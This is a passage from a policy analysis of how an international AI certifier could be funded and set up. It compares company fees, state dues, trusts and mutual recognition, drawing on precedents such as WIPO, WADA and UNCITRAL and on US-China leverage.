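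There is no clear sign that the subsidies or fees bought China influence over WIPO, and neither gave it extra votes. China's candidate to lead the agency lost heavily in March 2020, just after China had overtaken the United States as the largest source of applications.

China has had influence at WIPO by means other than company fees. It repeatedly blocked the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit behind Wikipedia, from becoming an observer there. WIPO's members normally decide such matters by consensus, so one determined government can hold them up whether or not its companies file patents.

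WIPO is only weak evidence that subsidised fees are fairly harmless, because it has thousands of small payers and does not judge their inventions. If Beijing reimbursed the example certifier's three Chinese customers, it would be paying $30 million a year towards an organisation whose findings it cared about. The certifier should therefore ask each company to declare any public money it receives for the fee. It need not refuse a subsidy that is open to any developer and does not depend on the result.

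### Grouping the payers by home government

Separate company accounts can hide how much of the certifier's income one government could stop. The example certifier might have a dozen customers, none paying more than a fifth of its budget, and still get 60 per cent of its money from companies under US jurisdiction and 30 per cent from those under Chinese jurisdiction.

Losing a group of customers would also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose $40 million of the $100 million budget pays for fixed costs such as management, secure computers and work on the standard, and the other $60 million rises and falls with the fees. The effect of each group withholding for a year would be:

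| Group that stops paying | Income lost | Testing costs saved | Shortfall | Fee increase needed from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | $60 million | $36 million | $24 million | 60% |
| Chinese firms | $30 million | $18 million | $12 million | 17% |
| Firms from elsewhere | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | 4% |

Washington could thus cause twice the shortfall that Beijing could, and the remaining customers would have much more trouble covering it. They might accept a 17 per cent increase, but probably not a 60 per cent one. Firms from elsewhere have several home governments, so they are unlikely to stop paying at the same time.

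Beijing has more bargaining power than the fees alone give it, though. The certifier exists to test models from both countries, so if the Chinese firms left, it would lose its main purpose even if it could balance its budget by raising fees. Its managers might concede a lot to keep those firms.

Voting rights could make the imbalance better or worse. Suppose votes followed fees and each group voted together:

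- If decisions needed a simple majority, the American firms could pass anything alone.
- If they needed two-thirds, the American firms would need one other group. The Chinese firms, with 30 per cent, would have no more power than the firms with 10 per cent, because either could supply the missing votes.
- If they needed three-quarters, the American and Chinese firms would have to agree, and the others' votes would never matter.

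A 15-seat board with five American, five Chinese and five other members would prevent either side from passing a decision alone, however much its companies paid, but either side could still threaten to leave. The UN has the same weakness. Global Governance Forum's *Earmarked Funding at the United Nations* describes it as an organisation where countries have equal votes but very unequal financial power. Völkerrechtsblog recounts that in 1986 an American threat to withhold money led a UN budget committee to formalise decision-making by consensus, even though the General Assembly could still approve the budget by a two-thirds vote.

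Daugirdas suggests limiting the share of a project that any one donor may fund. A limit on each company would not help here, since the danger is that several companies stop paying at the same time. The certifier could instead limit the combined share from companies with the same home government. To bring the American share down to 40 per cent without new customers, however, it would have to cut American fees from $60 million to about $27 million, losing a third of its total income.

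### When competition between companies helps

Defenders of company fees can reply that a government would find it harder to direct a dozen competing firms than one finance ministry. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu compete for the same customers. If DeepSeek gave up its certificate to please an official, Zhipu could keep its own and sell to the foreign buyers DeepSeek had lost. American companies don't all respond to their government in the same way either. OpenAI limited a release when the administration asked it to, while Anthropic resisted a request to withdraw a model until it received an order.

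This is a good argument when a government can only ask firms to stop paying. Suppose each of the three Chinese firms had an even chance of agreeing and decided independently. The chance that all three would stop would be one in eight. On average, the certifier would lose $15 million of the $30 million, and it would probably still have some Chinese models to test.

The argument fails if the government gives an order, because the three decisions are then a single decision. It also fails if officials can withhold something that every company needs. An American developer may depend on Pentagon contracts, and a Chinese one on permission for its engineers to travel. A request can then work like an order even if nobody mentions a penalty. The certifier would see rivals with different commercial interests leave within days of each other.

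Competition between companies doesn't protect against state influence either when they all want the same thing as their government. Every American developer might prefer a weaker test for cyberattack capabilities, and the administration might agree because it wanted them to release models sooner. No company would give an American rival an advantage by supporting the change. A 5 per cent government stake in each company would strengthen this shared interest, since the government would profit whichever company did best.

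## Choosing between company fees and contributions from states

If governments paid for the certifier, nobody would have to ask whether DeepSeek's fee really came from the Chinese government. UN bodies usually raise money from governments through assessed contributions, or dues. The UN General Assembly sets its scale of dues every three years. It starts with each country's share of world income, then gives discounts to countries with heavy foreign debt or low incomes, and the other members cover the difference. No member pays less than 0.001 per cent of the budget or more than 22 per cent, and the least developed countries pay at most 0.01 per cent.

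The United States pays the maximum of 22 per cent (Cogan 2025, *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations*). China pays about 20 per cent under the scale for 2025 to 2027, up from about 15 per cent under the previous one.

### What each government would owe

If every UN member joined the example certifier, which spends $100 million a year, the US government would owe $22 million and the Chinese government $20 million. Together they would pay $42 million, less than half of the $90 million their companies would pay in fees. Everyone else's share would rise from $10 million to $58 million.

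| Where the money comes from | Company fees | UN scale, all members | UN scale, if the US stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $60 million | $22 million | Nothing |
| China | $30 million | $20 million | About $26 million |
| Everywhere else | $10 million | $58 million | About $74 million |

Rich countries with few frontier developers would pay most of the extra cost. Japan would owe about $7 million, Britain about $4 million, and a country at the minimum rate $1,000.

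The certifier could adjust the UN scale by limiting the share that any one member pays. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) is designing a legal advisory centre for governments that foreign investors sue, and its staff tested several formulas on 20 hypothetical members. Under the unadjusted UN scale, France and three other developed countries would have paid almost 83 per cent of the budget, according to UNCITRAL's *Operationalization of the Advisory Centre on International Investment Dispute Resolution*. The staff therefore tested limits of 10 and 20 per cent per member. In the example certifier, a 20 per cent limit would have Washington and Beijing pay $20 million each, and both might find equal payments easier to defend at home than paying more than the other. A 10 per cent limit would leave $80 million to the other members, who would probably refuse.

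States have a legal duty to pay assessed contributions, but nobody can collect the money by force. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member normally loses its vote in the General Assembly once its debt equals what it owed for the previous two years. If the certifier copied this rule, the United States could run up a debt of $44 million before losing its vote. Other organisations can bar a debtor from election to their smaller governing bodies, end its membership or seek a court judgment, according to Völkerrechtsblog. These penalties work mainly on governments that want to stay in the organisation.

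### Why some states would prefer to pay

No government has publicly taken a position on certification fees for an international AI certifier, but some statements by governments and UN officials on related questions support assessed contributions.

One reason to fund the certifier through state contributions is that a government that pays its share can claim an equal part in running it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Under the example certifier's fees, a handful of companies from two countries would supply nine-tenths of the money. The certifier's charter could still give Brazil or Kenya a vote, but its managers would know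 that the organisation would close if those companies left.

Chinese scholars make a similar argument about Washington. In May 2026 Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not passively accept rules for assessing risks or checking compliance that Washington drew up alone. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* translates her remarks and those of several colleagues. Cai supports exchanging methods for evaluating models and for attacking them to find weaknesses, as long as both sides do it. She also wants global AI governance to include developing countries, not just a few technological powers.

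Cai objects to who defines the rules, so dues alone would not resolve her objection. She would presumably still object if the Chinese government paid its full $20 million to a certifier that applied an American standard, but a certifier that charged fees might satisfy her if Chinese experts helped write its standard. Her views are not official policy, and neither she nor the other scholars quoted discuss fees.

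Some states would also distrust an inspector that foreign companies pay. The closest official discussion is the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report on voluntary financing for AI capacity-building, which proposes a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and trained staff. Governments and charities would provide the core of an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Large technology platforms could also voluntarily contribute 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their digital transactions. At the lower rate, platforms handling $1 trillion of transactions would give $100 million, equal to the example certifier's annual budget.

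The report proposes that the fund accept companies' money, with safeguards. An independent technical panel would review the fund's spending, and an advisory group would give small donors and civil society a say so that commercial interests did not dominate. The fund would also publish its contributions and decisions. This suggests that UN officials think the risks of taking company money can be managed. The risk would be greater for a certifier, because it would judge the companies that paid it, whereas the fund would give out grants.

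Public accountability is another argument for dues. Legislatures vote on the money and can ask ministers what the certifier did with it, whereas no legislator has to approve a fee paid by a company. But governments can also require audits and published accounts from an organisation funded by fees, which weakens this argument. WIPO, the UN patent agency, gets most of its income from applicants and still reports to its member states.

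### Why others would refuse

The US government is the clearest opponent of global AI bodies. *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly in February 2026 to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI, over strong American objections. The panel only assesses evidence and has no power over any developer. In his September speech to the assembly, Trump was just as hostile to global control of AI. Since the administration objected even to a scientific panel, it is unlikely to ask Congress for $22 million a year to fund inspectors.

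The administration also wants to spend less on international organisations. Cogan reports that its budget request for 2026 would have cut the account that pays most American dues from $1.54 billion to $264 million. The certifier's $22 million would take about a twelfth of what remained. When the White House asked Congress to cancel earlier funding, it argued that the cuts would encourage organisations to "seek contributions from other member nations and donors". Fees from developers would fit that argument better than dues, because the fees would cost the US Treasury nothing.

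But the request kept dues for bodies that the administration said "make America safer and more secure", including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and the UN's civil aviation agency. It dropped dues for WIPO, the World Trade Organization and the UN itself. The three bodies that kept their dues all deal with dangerous technology, and the first two send inspectors into other countries. A certifier that mainly tested whether models helped people build biological weapons might therefore have a better chance of US funding than a general AI agency. This is an inference from how the administration treats nuclear and chemical inspectors, and it has not offered any such funding for AI.

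European governments have given fewer clues about which method they prefer. The EU's aviation regulator charges the manufacturers whose aircraft it examines, while Britain funds its AI Security Institute from taxes, so Europeans evidently accept either method at home. Neither practice shows whether Britain would pay $4 million a year towards testing mostly American and Chinese models.

European governments could reasonably object to spending taxpayers' money on the certifier. The developers can easily afford the fees, and if states paid dues instead, the developers would get the same certificate for free. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress on private AI auditors, reflects the view that developers should pay for their own examinations.

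Developing countries have less reason to worry about the cost, because many of them would pay very little under the UN scale. Even so, governments at UNCITRAL's meetings discussed excusing the least developed countries from dues, or charging them a single fee for perhaps ten years of access. Poorer countries also have other uses for AI money. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the Secretary-General's report. Their governments might support a certifier in principle but prefer that any new money go to computers and training.

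### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile founded an international AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which many of these countries have joined. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined shortly afterwards, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows technical standards in China.

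WAICO's members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Malaysia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Serbia and Georgia. Neither the United States nor any EU country has joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO now had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. The ministry also said China would keep working to get the organisation running, so it cannot yet test anything.

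WAICO has only two organs, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. According to SESEC, the Council can also set up working groups and admit observers from countries that have not joined. The US could therefore send an observer without joining, if the Council agreed and the US administration wanted to.

It is unclear how WAICO will be funded. State television's summary of the agreement, which Yicai carried, lists the organisation's aims, principles, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. It does not mention dues, a budget or company money, though the list is not meant to be complete. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to "joint contribution", but this is part of a standard Chinese diplomatic slogan and does not specify what members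 would owe.

The UN scale would be an awkward choice for WAICO. China's share is 20 per cent, about three times the other members' combined share, so China would have to supply roughly three-quarters of the budget. If WAICO ran the example certifier on those terms, Beijing would pay about $75 million a year. American officials could call it a Chinese organisation even more easily than if three Chinese companies paid $30 million.

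WAICO's priorities are training people in developing countries, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. It does not currently plan to act as a certifier. Yicai reports that Chinese officials have promised that joining will not unnecessarily restrict any country's AI development. That promise probably helps recruit members, but it would be hard to keep if WAICO began refusing certificates.

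Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually matter more as a rule-maker. It could adopt binding principles or guidelines without negotiating another treaty, and the UN might then find it difficult to leave WAICO out of its own AI discussions. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Central European think tank on Asia, suggests that it may be a mistake to start by treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body. There are no Council decisions to examine yet, but her reading fits the published priorities better. A CEIAS colleague still warns that Serbia's membership should alarm Europe, because it lends early legitimacy to China's alternative to rights-based rules.

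WAICO could supply the treaty and the governments that the example certifier lacks. It would also have the problem Cai sees in American frameworks, but with the US and China in opposite positions. OpenAI's home government would not be on the Council that approved the standard, while DeepSeek's would host the organization and probably pay the most.

### Whether governments pay on time

Treaty obligations have not stopped the United States from withholding money. According to Cogan, by May 2025 it owed $1.5 billion to the UN's regular budget and a similar amount for peacekeeping, and had paid nothing from the account for its dues since Trump took office that January. Congress had already approved this spending, but the administration then asked it to cancel some. Congress agreed to the first request, which included more than $200 million in assessed contributions, but did not act on the second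 before the money expired in September.

The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026 with dues unpaid. It fell behind on its dues to WIPO too, while American companies kept paying WIPO's patent fees. On this record, companies that need a service are a safer source of American money than the US government.

China generally pays its UN dues in full but has been paying later in the year. In 2024 its regular budget payment arrived near the end of the year, leaving the UN little time to spend it. UN rules require the organisation to credit unspent money back to its members, even if it went unspent only because it came too late, so paying late can do some of the same damage as not paying.

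Both problems would quickly affect the example certifier. Suppose the United States paid nothing one year, China paid its $20 million in the last week of December, and every other government paid on 1 January. The certifier would start with $58 million and spend about $8.3 million a month. Without reserves, it would run out of money at the end of July.

The experience of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) shows that a government can withhold dues because it dislikes a tester's decision about a rival. In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. The Chinese authorities blamed contamination in a hotel kitchen, and WADA accepted the explanation. Some of the swimmers later won medals at the Tokyo Olympics. The case became public in 2024, and American anti-doping officials accused WADA of failing to enforce its rules. A reviewer appointed by WADA found no favouritism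 towards China, but the Americans were not satisfied.

In January 2025 the US government confirmed that it had not paid its 2024 dues to the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA). The dues were about $3.6 million, around 6 per cent of WADA's annual budget, and the US lost its place in WADA's leadership for not paying them. WADA survived partly because governments provide only half of its money and the Olympic movement provides the rest.

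An AI certifier could easily face the same dispute. If it certified a DeepSeek model that American officials considered dangerous, the US government could withhold $22 million without affecting OpenAI's certificate, but an American developer that withheld its fee in protest would lose its own certificate. Companies therefore have a reason to keep paying that governments lack, at least while some market requires the certificate. The certifier could remove this difference by refusing to test models from countries in arrears, but it would then punish developers for their governments' debts and learn nothing about their models.

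Fees also have a financial advantage over dues, because the certifier's costs fall when the firms paying them leave. If the American firms left, the example certifier would lose their fees but would no longer have to test their models, so it would be only $24 million short. If the US government withheld its dues, the certifier would be $22 million short and would still have all the American models to test. The shortfall would be $12 million if the Chinese firms left and $20 million if the Chinese government withheld its dues. So although dues spread the bill among far more payers, they would barely reduce the damage Washington could do and would increase the damage Beijing could do.

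### Combining dues, fees and donations

The certifier could combine several sources of funding. UNCITRAL's planned advisory centre, a careful but untested design, would combine member dues, fees for services and voluntary contributions. By May 2026, its planners had settled on an expected budget of about $4.5 million, but governments were still discussing where to put the centre and how many members it needed before it could open (UNCITRAL, 2026).

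Under UNCITRAL's plan, the host country would donate the money to set up the centre, and dues would cover its regular running costs. Governments that wanted help with a case would pay a $5,000 retainer plus an hourly rate of $250, $400 or $550, depending on which group of countries they belonged to. A case needing 100 hours would cost between $30,000 and $60,000. These fees must not exceed the cost of the work. Non-member governments would normally pay at least as much as the centre's richest members.

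Some of this would transfer badly to AI. UNCITRAL bases its prices partly on how developed a country is, and Washington and Beijing would certainly argue about China's group. The certifier could avoid the argument by giving discounts to small companies from anywhere. But the division of costs suits a certifier well:

| Cost | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and the first secure computers | Donation from the host country | It is a single expense, so the certifier does not depend on the donor next year |
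| Writing the standard, management and appeals | Dues | Developers should not fund the rules they have to meet |
| Testing models | Fees | Income and costs change together |
| Training inspectors from poorer countries | Donations | Cuts would not affect anyone's certificate |

Donations need the strictest oversight because donors can attach conditions that divert an organisation from its purpose. UNCITRAL's draft rules let the centre accept donations from governments, organisations or others if it discloses them in its annual report and they create no conflict of interest. A frontier developer's donation to an AI certifier would almost always create such a conflict.

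Suppose government dues covered the example certifier's $40 million of fixed costs and company fees covered the $60 million of testing. On the UN scale, the US government would owe $8.8 million, China's $8 million and other governments $23.2 million. If companies shared the testing bill in the same proportions as before, American firms would pay $36 million, Chinese firms $18 million and other firms $6 million.

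Combining company fees with state contributions is more robust than relying on either alone. If the American companies left, the certifier would lose $36 million of income, but the work it had to do would also fall by $36 million. If the US government stopped paying too, the certifier would be $8.8 million short, compared with $24 million under fees alone. If the Chinese companies and government both left, the shortfall would be $8 million instead of $12 million. These figures are a little optimistic because the certifier could not dismiss its testers immediately. Losing either country's models would also still defeat much of the certifier's purpose.

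Other governments would have to pay $23.2 million, which is much less than $58 million but still a substantial sum. Because they would be funding most of the work on the standard, they could reasonably insist on votes in return. UNCITRAL also proposes to separate a member's priority for help from the size of its contribution. An AI certifier could likewise test models in the order that developers applied, so that money doesn't decide who gets served first.

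The United States might let its companies pay fees but refuse to join or pay dues. The certifier could then charge American developers more, as customers from a non-member country. A surcharge of about 24 per cent would raise the $8.8 million in missing dues. American developers might object to paying more because of their government's decision. They would also be helping to fund fixed costs that dues were supposed to keep separate from fees. The certifier could spend the surcharge on computers and buildings and leave the standard to the governments that had joined.

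Timing the two sources of money is harder. UNCITRAL assumed that dues would have to cover almost all of the budget for the first three to five years, because fees would take time to build up. For an AI certifier, fees would probably come first, because developers could start paying as soon as they wanted certificates, while governments would need to agree on a treaty, a scale of contributions and a budget. Until they did, fees or early donations would have to pay for the standard as well.

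Governments willing to pay early could put money into an endowment, and could not later withhold that money. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law, which helps developing countries with trade disputes, began this way. Under its founding agreement, published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs (2001), members' contributions go into an endowment fund, and the centre pays its annual costs from the fund's income, fees and any donations. Endowing all of the example certifier's fixed costs would take $1 billion, assuming a return of 4 per cent a year, and governments are very unlikely to provide that. But if the team that writes the standard cost $5 million a year, $125 million would support it permanently. A dozen willing governments could raise that amount without waiting for the United States or China.

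## Setting up a payment route and preparing for its loss

Before the certifier can collect money, its founders have to decide its legal form. Governments could create it by treaty and give it legal immunities, or a few people could register it as a private non-profit under the host country's law.

### Treaty body or private non-profit

A private non-profit is much quicker to set up. A Swiss association needs little more than written statutes, so the certifier could exist within weeks. But Swiss courts would have the same power over it as over any other private organisation, so a judge could freeze its accounts or order it to hand over a developer's files.

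Governments take longer. China proposed WAICO, its AI cooperation organisation, a year before the signing reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In August, SESEC found that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. This pace is fairly fast for a treaty body, but WAICO didn't need the agreement of the US or any EU government.

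In return for the delay, a treaty body normally gets immunity. The host country promises that its courts and police will not seize the organisation's money, search its offices or take its records. If DeepSeek won a $25 million judgment against the certifier in a Chinese court, immunity would protect the certifier's money in Geneva from that claim. Developers would want something in exchange for losing the right to sue, and organisations with immunity usually offer arbitration.

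Immunity protects what the certifier already has, but it doesn't help a developer whose own government forbids it to pay. If the US government ordered Anthropic to withhold its fee, Anthropic would have to comply, and the certifier would have no legal claim against the government. Immunity also applies only in countries that grant it. The US president can extend it to organisations in which the United States takes part, but in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) the Supreme Court held that such organisations have no more protection from lawsuits than foreign governments do. Foreign governments can be sued over commercial activity, which appears to include selling tests for a fee.

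*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) considers three forms for an international AI body: a UN organisation, an independent non-profit, and a partnership in which governments, companies and charities share the board. Private bodies tend to act faster, while intergovernmental ones have more legitimacy. Two of the paper's examples of partnerships, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, are in Geneva, and Switzerland has granted both immunities without a treaty among their members. The example certifier could likewise register as a non-profit and then ask its host country for the same immunities.

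Even a neutral host country can restrict payments when its main trading partners do. Switzerland, for example, has adopted most of the EU's sanctions on Russia.

### Direct fees

The simplest route is a separate contract between the certifier and each developer. The developer pays a deposit and submits its model. The certifier runs the tests, sends the result and collects the balance, whether the model passes or fails.

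Under current rules, all three Chinese developers in the earlier example could pay this way. Separate contracts also keep one company's legal trouble from affecting the others. But any government can stop its own developers' payments with a letter or a telephone call. The developers gain the most control because the certifier needs each of them to renew, so regulators in other countries may trust the certificate less.

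### Fees that governments collect

Governments could collect the money and send it on, much as national patent offices do for WIPO, the UN patent agency:

1. The governments agree with the certifier on the amounts and a payment date.
2. Each government passes a rule that makes its developers pay a national agency.
3. The agency collects the fees and sends the certifier one sum.
4. The certifier credits each developer and starts testing.

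Washington would need a new law to pass fees from AI firms to the certifier, because a US agency must normally deposit what it collects in the Treasury and cannot spend it without authority from Congress. The FRONTIER Act, the bill on private AI auditors, would let the Commerce Department charge large developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of running the register, so Commerce could not forward that money to a certifier in Geneva. Chinese administrative charges normally need the finance ministry's approval and go into the state budget, so Beijing would have to authorise both the charge and the transfer.

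This route gives governments the most control over the money. A ministry that missed one payment would cut off three Chinese developers at once, and it could blame the delay on its budget. Other states might prefer this route to direct fees because officials would be publicly accountable for the payments.

### Prepaid fees in trust

A developer could pay in advance to a trustee, such as a bank in Switzerland or Singapore, which would release the money as the certifier did the work. If DeepSeek deposited $10 million on 1 January, the certifier could draw about $833,000 a month. If Beijing banned further payments at the end of June, $5 million would remain.

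UNCITRAL's planners have discussed something similar for their legal advisory centre. Members could deposit any amount, and the centre would deduct their dues from the balance and the interest it earned. Members who paid five or ten years ahead might get lower dues, or dues fixed for that period.

Refunds are the hardest part of the arrangement. If DeepSeek can reclaim unused money, it still has an interest in the account, and an American bank or trustee would have to freeze the account if the US Treasury blocked DeepSeek. Without a right to a refund, DeepSeek could lose $5 million if its own government turned the inspectors away. Few developers would risk more than a year's fees this way. A Chinese bank might also suspect that a five-year advance was a way of moving capital abroad.

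A trust therefore protects a payment already made from a later change of mind, but it cannot make a developer pay for the next year or a government admit inspectors. The people who write the trust deed have a lot of influence, because they set the conditions for releasing the money. Those conditions should be simple facts, such as whether the certifier has delivered a test report, and the deed should let the trustee decide whether they have been met.

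### National certifiers that recognise each other

Under mutual recognition, no fee would cross between the rivals:

1. The two governments agree on a common standard.
2. Each licenses certifiers at home, and its developers pay them.
3. An accreditation body, which checks the checkers, confirms that each certifier is competent.
4. The certifiers exchange certificates and short reports, leaving out controlled technology.
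5. Each government treats the other's certificate as equal to its own.

In other industries, accreditation bodies in the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) already inspect one another, so a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate or test report from another. American and Chinese bodies belong to both networks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes these networks as the infrastructure for recognising AI certificates but says they must first be extended to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, uses membership as one indicator of a country's ability to cooperate across borders.

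Aviation is a closer precedent. Trager and colleagues note that Chinese law recognises foreign airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules they were issued under meet the minimum standards of the UN's civil aviation organisation. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether other countries meet those standards, and can ban the airlines of countries that do not.

Payment and testing become much easier, because American developers pay American testers to examine their models. Trust becomes harder. Even ordinary products led to disputes over test laboratories and factory inspections in summer 2026. Either government could suddenly withdraw recognition, though its developers would still have a certificate valid at home.

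A neutral accreditor might help. Singapore planned to start approving private AI testing firms in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). The programme covers AI in fields such as healthcare, finance and hiring, but would need much more specialised staff to judge testers of frontier models.

### Certifying states instead of firms

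Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, so no international inspector would need to examine a company in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

Governments would first agree on minimum standards. Each country would then license large training runs, the companies behind them and the biggest data centres. The organisation would check whether each country's laws met the standards and whether its regulator enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Developers would deal only with their home regulator, so member states would most naturally pay for the organisation.

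The main argument for this design also counts against the example certifier. Inspectors need to know a lot about how a model works to judge whether it is safe. The paper argues that if one international body inspected all the leading companies, secrets would probably leak through it. Using domestic regulators reduces that danger, although whoever writes the standard still needs some of the same knowledge.

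The proposal also has a clever answer to weak enforcement. To keep its own certificate, a country would have to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. The proposal acknowledges that this arrangement could break down if a key market left, and the United States and China are the two most obvious candidates.

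The organisation would find it hard to refuse a certificate to the United States or China. If it found China's regulator inadequate, members would have to stop importing products made with Chinese AI, and many would prefer to change the finding. The paper also acknowledges that the major powers' interests diverge more on AI than on nuclear power or aviation. It suggests reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That would make Washington and Beijing more likely to join, but it would also give them more influence over their own assessments.

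Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect their companies for them. The example certifier could do that work, perhaps for the firms that provide its $10 million from outside the US and China.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | Is payment lawful? | Is testing lawful? | Can it resist a government's order? | Would other states accept it? | Who gains control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
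| Direct fees | Yes, unless sanctions block the payer | Yes for tests by prompts; deeper access may need licences | Poorly | Some would distrust company money | Developers |
| Fees that governments collect | Yes, after new rules in both countries | Same limits as direct fees | Very poorly, since one ministry can stop everything | More likely | Finance ministries and collecting agencies |
| Prepaid fees in trust | Yes, but sanctions could freeze the balance | Same limits as direct fees | Well until the deposit runs out | Similar to direct fees | Whoever writes the trust deed |
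| National certifiers | Yes | Easiest, because testers stay in their own country | Poorly, since each government licenses its own testers | Uncertain between rivals | National regulators |
| Certifying states | Yes, with money from members | Easiest for the same reason | Poorly against a major power | Likely among members | Member states, especially large ones |

National certifiers and certified states would avoid nearly every legal problem with payments and licences, but they would defeat most of the example certifier's purpose, because American and Chinese developers would no longer be paying the same inspector. If the founders want a shared inspector, direct fees with about a year's prepayment held in trust look like the best choice. Government collection would make sense only once both governments had shown that they would pay on time.

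### What a national certifier could look like

The FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed picture of an American payment route. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill's text, would require developers to hire a licensed verifier if, over the previous three years, they had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in a House committee in September.

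An organisation that wanted a licence would submit a plan setting out its test methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would make developers fix problems. It would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and report where its money came from. Once hired, the verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. At least every six months, it would send a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier another seven to judge whether that was enough.

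Commerce could revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, used obsolete methods or approved models that turned out to be inadequately protected. The bill would also shield a licensed verifier from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by a model it had assessed. A licence could therefore give the example certifier some protection in American courts without a treaty.

However, the bill has no provision for accepting a foreign verifier's work, which mutual recognition would require. Each verifier would propose its own methods, so two American verifiers might test the same model differently, and a Chinese regulator would have no single American standard to compare with its own. The bill also includes a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, and Beijing might weigh the benefits of an American model quite differently.

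The example certifier could join this system as a subcontractor, because the bill lets a verifier hire specialists for part of an assessment. An American organisation could inspect the weights and hire the certifier to test the model through prompts. But the certifier would then take on every legal duty that applied to its part of the work, including reporting imminent dangers to Washington.

China has no exact equivalent. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has one institution with both the skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. China's Cyberspace Administration holds much of the authority there. Companies must register generative AI services with it, and this is the main way they get official clearance for them.

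The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, does the work closest to an American verifier's. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) describes how CAICT invited Chinese companies to register models for safety tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates. In July 2025 CAICT reported on 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, the three developers in the earlier example. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

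So CAICT, a Chinese state body, is willing to give prominent Chinese models bad marks. But companies register by invitation, and CAICT anonymises most of its published results, so a regulator in Washington could not rely on them to decide whether to admit a particular model. CAICT would have to name the models in its results and give foreign experts a way to check its methods.

China also has something like the American licence for testers. In June 2026 the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, published a guide for companies seeking a qualification in AI security services. The lowest of the five levels requires at least four full-time certified security professionals and the ability to assess a model's training environment, data and risks. It costs 36,000 yuan (about $5,300) for three years, and the centre can suspend or cancel the certificate. The qualification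 shows that a company can do security work, but it does not oblige any developer to hire the company or give it access to an unreleased model.

Two other Chinese bodies may be less suitable partners than they seem. The China AI Safety and Development Association, often presented abroad as China's AI safety institute, is a network that does no testing itself, according to Asia Society. One member with testing expertise, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, so Americans would need to be careful about what they shared with it. China's national computer emergency response team could become another candidate. In May 2026 it announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative* (2026) lists as still under deliberation.

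### When competitors fund the same body

American, European and Chinese competition laws all restrict agreements between rivals. Rivals can normally pay the same tester, just as they can hire the same accountant. But OpenAI and Anthropic would risk breaking these laws if they used the certifier to learn each other's release dates, agreed to delay their models together, or wrote a standard that only companies of their size could afford to meet. Customers who jointly refused to pay until the certifier dropped a difficult test might also be running an unlawful boycott.

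If standards organisations notify the authorities, a 2004 US law limits the damages they risk. The law covers the use of their standards in certification, but it does not protect the companies taking part. The certifier should therefore let its own staff set prices, accept any developer on the same terms, and prevent developers on its board from seeing rivals' test results and schedules.

### Following one $10 million fee

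Suppose DeepSeek pays $10 million directly to the certifier in Geneva. The money and the testing go through several checks, though no government has to approve the fee itself.

| Step | Permission or check | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek signs the contract | None at present | China's planning agency could demand approval first, as it has for American investment in AI companies |
| It clears the technical information for export | Registration, or a licence for restricted technology | Officials refuse, or take the full nine weeks |
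| It files the contract with the local tax office | A filing | A dispute over who owes $600,000 in value-added tax |
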